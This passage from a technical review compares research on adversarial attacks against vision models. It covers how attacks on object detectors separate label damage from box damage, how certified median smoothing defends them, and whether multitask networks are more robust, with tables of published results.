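| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |

AlignDETR looked much more robust than the others under the general attack, but both variants destroyed its predictions. A benchmark that used only the general attack would have ranked it first of these six. DetecBench risks this kind of error by leaving out detector-specific attacks. Similarly, DRAW resisted attacks on its code but not attacks on its output.

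### Labels can change while the boxes stay in place

Winter and colleagues introduced two scores to separate the kinds of damage. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box counts as correct if it matches an object, whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly.

The study tested four attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and evaluated on PASCAL VOC photographs. CAA and EBAD are designed to change labels. OSFD distorts the network's internal features without targeting a particular error. Phantom Sponges adds the same pattern to every image to create false boxes, which also slows NMS. The table shows the relative drop in each score for attacks made using YOLOv3, whose weights the attacker knew. The last column shows the effect of the same perturbations on DINO,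 whose weights the attacker didn't use.

| Attack | YOLOv3: AP_loc | YOLOv3: CSR | YOLOv3: mAP | DINO: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −52.1% | −67.8% | −92.1% | −3.8% |
| EBAD | −19.5% | −51.0% | −74.5% | −4.5% |
| OSFD | −93.5% | −70.2% | −91.3% | −27.3% |
| Phantom Sponges | −10.1% | −11.4% | −16.0% | −2.3% |

EBAD cut YOLOv3's mAP by three quarters but its AP_loc by only a fifth, so an attacker can ruin a detector's labels while leaving most of its boxes usable. The benchmark has no attack that targets only coordinates, so its results don't show whether displacing the boxes while leaving the labels intact is equally easy.

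The two scores don't separate the errors completely. CSR divides by all real objects, including those the detector missed, so both lost boxes and wrong labels lower it. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 objects and labels 30 of them correctly. Its CSR is 30%, but it correctly labels 50% of the objects it finds, which would be a better measure of classification. AP_loc also falls when an attack adds false boxes, even if all the correct ones remain. This may be why OSFD lowered AP_loc more than it lowered CSR.

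The attacks also had different perturbation limits, with EBAD able to change each pixel by up to 30 levels and OSFD by about 7. But these L∞ limits are a poor guide to visibility. On LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure visible difference, OSFD scored 0.19, higher than the 0.11 scored by a weaker version of EBAD with a limit of 10 levels.

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but their evidence comes largely from DINO. The same OSFD perturbations cut the mAP of DETR by 89.5% and that of a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone by 85.5%. CAA and EBAD did little damage to that Mask R-CNN, but they also did little to YOLOX, a convolutional detector.

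DINO's resistance also depends on the attacker not knowing its weights. Yahn and colleagues used the weights of a Swin-L detector, also built on the DINO framework, to attack it, and its mAP fell by 87%. Perturbations can transfer poorly even between two implementations of the same detector. TOG, an older attack, reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 implementation it targeted from 78.7 to 1.9, but reduced another implementation's only from 75.8 to 59.5. Perturbations transfer better between versions of DETR. In Nazeri and colleagues' tests, PGD perturbations made on the standard DETR for COCO lowered the other versions' scores by at least as much as its own, but lowered Faster R-CNN's by only about half as much.

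Resizing can also undo much of an attack's effect. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with a limit of 30 levels, which reduced the mAP to 13.2 at the image size used in the attack. After they resized the images to their original dimensions, the mAP was 66.6, compared with 80.3 for clean images. AFOG's low scores therefore show what an attacker can achieve by controlling the exact pixels that enter the network.

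Winter and colleagues found that fine-tuning a detector on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving boxes and changing labels, defended it better than fine-tuning on any single attack. Zhang and Wang had reached a similar conclusion with their two losses.

### A majority vote for labels, a median for coordinates

To guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size could spoil a detection, Chiang and colleagues started from randomised smoothing, a method for classifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A small perturbation can change only a limited share of the labels, so if the most common one leads by enough, no such perturbation can change the output.

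A majority vote doesn't work for coordinates, because hardly any two noisy copies give exactly the same number. A few extreme values can distort the mean, but usually not the median. If the predicted left edge of a box is at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 600 pixels in five copies, the median is 102, while the mean is 201, far from any of the predictions.

The median also allows a much better guarantee, because it turns the coordinate into a series of yes-or-no votes. For any position, the defender can ask what share of the noisy copies place the edge to the left of it. Each copy answers yes or no, so the mathematics for classifiers applies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 length below ε, a share p can change at most to

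Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± ε/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44. Setting p to one half gives 7.5% and 92.5%. The median for the attacked image must therefore lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the predictions for the clean image.

If those two percentiles are 98 and 106 pixels, no permitted perturbation can move the median outside that range. The guarantee for a mean depends on the full range of possible outputs. In an image 600 pixels wide, if an edge's mean position is in the middle, the guarantee would only keep it between 45 and 555 pixels, even if the predictions for all the noisy copies were close together.

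Applying this to a detector takes extra work, because different noisy copies may produce different numbers of boxes in a different order:

1. Make 2,000 noisy copies of the image and remove most of the noise with DnCNN, the denoiser described earlier.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Group the boxes by class and by their position in a three-by-three grid, then sort each group by location, so that matching entries are likely to refer to the same object.
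4. For each coordinate, output the median and use the two percentiles as limits, with a small allowance for having only 2,000 samples.
5. Combine the upper and lower limits of the four coordinates into 16 possible boxes. If even the worst has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, the position is certified.

The method treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if its lower and upper limits are the same. If the limits differ, a median label makes little sense, because the classes are numbered arbitrarily. For example, if 40% of the copies are labelled class 1, 20% class 2 and 40% class 3, the median is class 2, the least common label. Grouping the boxes by class first avoids much of this problem.

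The guarantee covered few detections. With YOLOv3 on COCO, smoothing reduced the average precision on clean images from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4.2%. Without the denoiser, the average precision on clean images after smoothing was 9.5%, and the certified average precision was 0.4%. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were below 2%.

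The perturbation budget was also tiny. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 0.36 spread evenly over a 300-by-300 colour photograph changes each value by less than a fifth of a brightness level, while Zhang and Wang allowed changes of up to 8 levels.

The smoothed detector may be more robust than the certificate indicates. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it with DAG, its recall fell by only 1.1%. But the attack estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, and attacks of that kind have often missed harmful perturbations when used against random defences.

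## Comparisons that give several tasks the same encoder

In Balda and colleagues' comparison of autoencoders with a colouriser, the images and the architecture differed as well as the task, and the detector benchmark covers only one task. A fairer comparison would train the same encoder on the same photographs for each task and attack every network with the same budget. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) did this for eleven tasks, including autoencoding, in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to show that learning several tasks at once makes a network more robust, but their single-task networks also let us compare the tasks directly. The autoencoder's error grew more under attack than any other network's.

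### Eleven tasks and one encoder design

The photographs came from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. Mao and colleagues used a version with 9,464 images from 1,500 rooms, and tested the networks on rooms that were not in the training data. Every network used its own copy of ResNet-18 as the encoder, followed by a decoder for its task.

The segmentation network assigned each pixel a class, such as "chair". The others output continuous values: depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), surface curvature, edges, keypoints, the scene under different lighting (reshading), or the input image itself. No network classified whole photographs. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and a limit of 4 brightness levels, and it maximised each network's own loss.

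The errors are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), retested the main claim on the same eleven tasks and put the errors on a common scale, called relative task vulnerability:

v = average of (attacked error − clean error) / clean error

A score of 0 means no damage, and a score of 1 means the error doubled. The table applies this formula to the average errors that Mao and colleagues report for their single-task networks. For segmentation, the error is 1 minus the mean IoU, where IoU is calculated for pixel regions instead of boxes.

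| Task | Clean error | Attacked error | Relative vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | 0.035 | 0.593 | 16.1 |
| Reshading | 0.080 | 0.579 | 6.2 |
| Surface normals | 0.070 | 0.409 | 4.8 |
| 3D keypoints | 0.088 | 0.497 | 4.7 |
| Depth | 0.029 | 0.115 | 3.0 |
| Occlusion edges | 0.046 | 0.159 | 2.4 |
| Texture edges | 0.034 | 0.107 | 2.2 |
| 2D keypoints | 0.042 | 0.117 | 1.8 |
| Segmentation | 0.568 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
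| Curvature | 0.00080 | 0.00115 | 0.4 |

The table omits a second depth task, Euclidean depth, because its reported error is lower under attack than on clean images. An attack meant to maximise the error shouldn't lower it, so the figures probably contain a mistake.

The autoencoder's high score partly reflects how much the network amplified the perturbation, as well as its low clean error. Its average error rose by 0.56, so its output must have changed by at least that much per pixel value on average. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 4 levels is 0.031, and the network amplified the perturbation at least 18 times. If they run from 0 to 1, the change is 0.016 and the amplification is at least 36 times. The ordinary VAE that Xu and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 amplified its perturbation about 7 times.

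Several differences may explain why this autoencoder was more fragile than those in the 2016 experiment. It had no encoder noise and handled larger, more varied pictures. The attacker also only had to spoil the output, while Tabacof and colleagues tried to make the network produce a chosen image.

### A relative score can reverse the order

Dividing by the clean error makes a network look more robust on tasks it already does badly. Suppose an attack raises one network's error from 0.01 to 0.05 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The first network looks more vulnerable because its error grows fivefold while the second's doubles. Subtracting the clean error instead reverses the order, since the first error rises by 0.04 and the second by 0.20. In the table above, the autoencoder has the largest rise by either method, although subtraction is a fair comparison only if an error of 0.1 in brightness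 is as serious as one of 0.1 in a surface normal.

The segmentation score is also capped, because segmentation error can't exceed 1. A network with a clean error of 0.568 can't score above 0.76, so its score of 0.5 is about two thirds of the maximum.

*UniNet* (Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz, 2021) uses a different common scale, the share of the original performance retained after the attack. The segmentation network does badly on this scale, because its mean IoU fell from 43.2% to 13.4%, a loss of 69%. Measured by relative error, the same result is an increase of about 50%.

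The result also depends on how the evaluator averages. Ghamizi and colleagues compute the ratio of added error to clean error for each image and then average the ratios, so a few images with almost no clean error can dominate the average. If two images have clean errors of 0.001 and 0.099 and an attack adds 0.1 to each, the ratios are 100 and about 1, and their average is about 50. Dividing the average added error by the average clean error instead gives 2.

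This may be one reason why the two studies disagree about occlusion edges, the outlines where one object hides another. In Mao and colleagues' results these edges score 2.4, below surface normals and depth. Ghamizi and colleagues' single-task networks had the following scores with a budget of 8/255, twice as large:

| Task | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion edges | 22.6 | 81.8 |
| Surface normals | 10.8 | 19.0 |
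| Euclidean depth | 6.4 | 20.2 |
| Depth | 5.6 | 23.9 |
| Segmentation | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Depth moved from fourth place to second under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, so the ranking also depends on the attack. Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks for autoencoding but left that task out of the published tables, so the tables can't be used to check the high score in the earlier study.

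### Do many outputs protect a network?

Mao and colleagues argue that a network with many outputs is harder to attack because the changes that would damage different outputs partly cancel out. Their theorem treats the attacker's gradient as the average of M gradients, one for each task. If these gradients are equally large on average and every pair has correlation ρ, the size of the average gradient is proportional to

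√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

An attack on four unrelated tasks at once raises their average loss half as fast as an attack on one task raises that task's loss. The ratio rises to 0.79 when the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1, meaning no protection, when they are perfectly correlated.

They also apply the theorem to single pixels, treating a segmentation network as one task per pixel. They tested this on a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, by attacking random subsets of its output pixels. As the subsets grew, the gradient shrank and the network classified a larger share of the attacked pixels correctly.

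This could help explain why image outputs sometimes seem hard to attack, but it doesn't fit the autoencoder's result. The autoencoder outputs three colour values per pixel and the depth network only one, yet the autoencoder's relative error rose about five times as much. The theorem assumes that all gradients are about the same size, and differences between tasks can easily outweigh the effect of cancellation.

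The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who targets only one output. That attacker can ignore the other outputs' gradients, so no gradients cancel. Mao and colleagues therefore tested this case separately. They trained 110 networks, each on a main task and a helper task, and attacked only the main task. The helper improved the main task's result under attack in 90 pairs, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10.2%. Without the ten pairs whose main task was Euclidean depth, these figures fall to 81 of 100 and 9.0%.

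The selection of networks probably inflated the gain. For each pair, the researchers tried two weights for the helper's loss and kept the more robust network. They did not choose the single-task networks from two candidates in this way.

When autoencoding was the main task, adding a helper task reduced its error under attack in only three of ten pairs, and on average the error rose by 0.9%. As a helper, however, autoencoding cut the error of depth estimation under attack by 57%.

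### Stronger attacks removed much of the gain

Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed that adding tasks improves robustness for L2 budgets, but found this benefit unreliable for L∞ budgets, for budgets above 4/255 and for larger encoders. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the two-task networks were more vulnerable than the matching single-task network when the attacker targeted one task.

The paper states that single-task networks were no more vulnerable than multi-task ones under L∞ attacks, but its results are more mixed. In its main table, which uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, adding a task lowered vulnerability in 11 of 20 pairs. It helped with surface normals and occlusion edges in every pair, but never with segmentation.

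Under Auto-PGD, the number of task pairs that benefited fell to 9 of 20. Each of the four tasks added to occlusion-edge prediction made it less vulnerable to PGD but more vulnerable to Auto-PGD. The added tasks had apparently made the edges harder for PGD to attack without making them robust.

Changing the task weights also gave a false impression of robustness. With segmentation as the helper for depth, weights chosen for good clean performance cut depth's vulnerability under PGD from 5.74 with equal weights to 1.25. Under Auto-PGD, it was 17.17 with equal weights and 18.27 with the chosen ones. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to masked gradients. Mao and colleagues also gave their helpers small weights and didn't use Auto-PGD, so some of their gains may come from masked gradients. On street scenes, though, small gains for segmentation and depth remained under 100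 steps of PGD and two other attacks.

Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. For equally weighted tasks, they proved that attacking one more task raises the vulnerability of the whole network by at most

ε · (G_new + G_max)

where G_new is the average size of the new task's gradient and G_max is that of the largest gradient among the tasks already under attack. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a vulnerable task makes the network worse. In their experiments the network's vulnerability often rose as they attacked more tasks, and segmentation contributed most to the rise.

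Segmentation was also the least vulnerable task by the relative score. The results probably conflict because this experiment added up raw losses. Segmentation used cross-entropy, which can grow very large, while the other tasks used the average absolute error. The same network can therefore rank as the weakest or the strongest depending on whether the evaluator divides by the clean error.

An attacker can also correct for differences in scale. Ghamizi and colleagues designed an attack that gives more weight to tasks whose losses are rising slowly. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem with camouflage patterns meant to fool both a detector and a segmentation network. Adding the two losses with equal weight made their gradients conflict and weakened the attack on both networks. This kind of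 cancellation can therefore come partly from how the attacker combines the losses.

Added tasks may still be useful alongside adversarial training. Mao and colleagues found that adding tasks to an adversarially trained segmentation network raised its mean IoU under attack by up to 2.4 points. *GAT* (2023) combines the two methods in classifiers and reports 56.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which is higher than the accuracy of eight other forms of adversarial training.

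### One frozen encoder for three tasks

In the experiments on single-task networks, each network learned its own encoder weights. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, kept each encoder's weights the same across tasks. They took eight ResNet-50 encoders that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained a new head for each task. Seven of the encoders were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from unlabelled photographs, typically by giving similar codes to two altered versions of the same picture. The eighth had learned from labelled photographs.

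The heads were a linear classifier, the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ and the detector Faster R-CNN. The attacks also changed with the task:

- For classification, the researchers averaged 34 attacks, of which 18 computed a perturbation for each image and 16 used one perturbation for all images.
- For segmentation, they averaged seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and DAG.
- For detection, they ran an attack called T-SEA, which aims to transfer between detectors, with seven different optimisers.

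The table shows how much of its clean score each encoder lost on average, so lower is better. Pascal VOC and Cityscapes test segmentation, and INRIA Person and COCO test detection.

| Encoder | ImageNet labels | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes | INRIA Person | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 74% | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| BYOL | 48% | 75% | 84% | 80% | 55% |
| VICReg | 48% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 57% |
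| Barlow Twins | 49% | 73% | 77% | 75% | 50% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 74% | 76% | 85% | 60% |
| DINO | 55% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Supervised | 55% | 78% | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| SwAV | 57% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 56% |

An encoder's robustness in ImageNet classification was a good guide to its robustness in classifying other image datasets. When the encoders stayed frozen, the rank correlation between the losses was 0.93. ImageNet robustness was a poor guide to the other tasks. The rank correlations with ImageNet, calculated from the losses in the table, are 0.50 for Pascal VOC, −0.81 for Cityscapes, −0.29 for INRIA Person and 0.55 for COCO. The supervised encoder lost the most on Pascal VOC and the least on Cityscapes, so the order changed even between two segmentation datasets. However, these correlations are based on only eight encoders, and seven of them were within three points of each other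 on Cityscapes.

Çağatan and colleagues found that all the encoders did about equally badly, and suggest that the attacks on segmentation therefore mainly exploit the head. But several of the attacks were strong enough to destroy the predictions whatever the encoder, so they can't reveal a difference between encoders. DAG, for example, left every network with a mean IoU below 0.1% on Pascal VOC.

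The averages also combine very different results from individual attacks, which Çağatan and colleagues list in the supplementary material. On INRIA Person, PGD left every frozen encoder with an mAP of at least 74, while four of the other optimisers cut every encoder's mAP below 10. The ranking therefore depended heavily on BIM, which left SimCLR with 6.8 and DINO with 54.9. PGD and BIM are nearly the same method, so their different results may come from their settings. If the attacker could choose the most effective of the seven optimisers for each encoder, no encoder would keep an mAP above 2.1.

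These figures don't support a ranking of the tasks. Classification lost the smallest share of its performance on average, but that average includes weak attacks, such as changing a single pixel, and the other tests had no comparable attacks. With a strong enough attack, classification accuracy also fell to zero for every encoder.

Deliberately added robustness can also be limited to one task. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) examined self-supervised encoders made more robust by adversarial fine-tuning methods, which their designers had tested only on classification. On other tasks, such as segmentation and depth estimation, the fine-tuning significantly worsened performance, both on clean images and under attack.

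### The head, the loss and the metric still differ

Gurulingan and colleagues combined more of these controls in UniNet, which has one encoder for detection, depth and three related tasks. They trained it on all five tasks together on Cityscapes and used PGD to attack each loss separately, including the detector's class and box losses. Attacks on one object-identity task strongly affected the others, and attacks on either of the two depth tasks strongly affected the other. The two groups affected each other unequally. They measured how damage spreads between tasks but didn't include autoencoding.

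| | Mao and colleagues, Ghamizi and colleagues | Çağatan and colleagues | Gurulingan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder architecture | Same | Same | Same |
| Encoder weights | Different for single-task networks | Same | Same |
| Photographs | Same | Different | Same |
| Attack method | Same | Different | Same for PGD |
| Head, loss and metric | Different | Different | Different |
| Autoencoding included | Yes | No | No |

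The head can matter even when the encoder is frozen. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much a one-step attack changed the direction of the classifier's scores, relative to how much it changed the direction of the encoder's output. This ratio and a similar one for the size of the shift together accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between encoders on three datasets. With two ratios and only eight encoders, chance alone would account for about 29% on average. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoders along with the heads, the share that the ratios accounted for fell to 52% on one dataset and 5% on another.

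Mao and colleagues even varied the training method, using a different optimiser for some tasks to get better results. The attack's objective also matched the reported metric more closely for some tasks than for others. For depth and autoencoding, PGD maximised the same absolute error that the researchers reported, but for segmentation it maximised cross-entropy while they reported mean IoU. On street scenes, 100 steps of PGD reduced a segmentation network's mean IoU to 10.2%, whereas Houdini, an attack that targets IoU directly, reduced it to 5.0%. Part of the gap between segmentation and the regression tasks may therefore come from attacking segmentation less directly.
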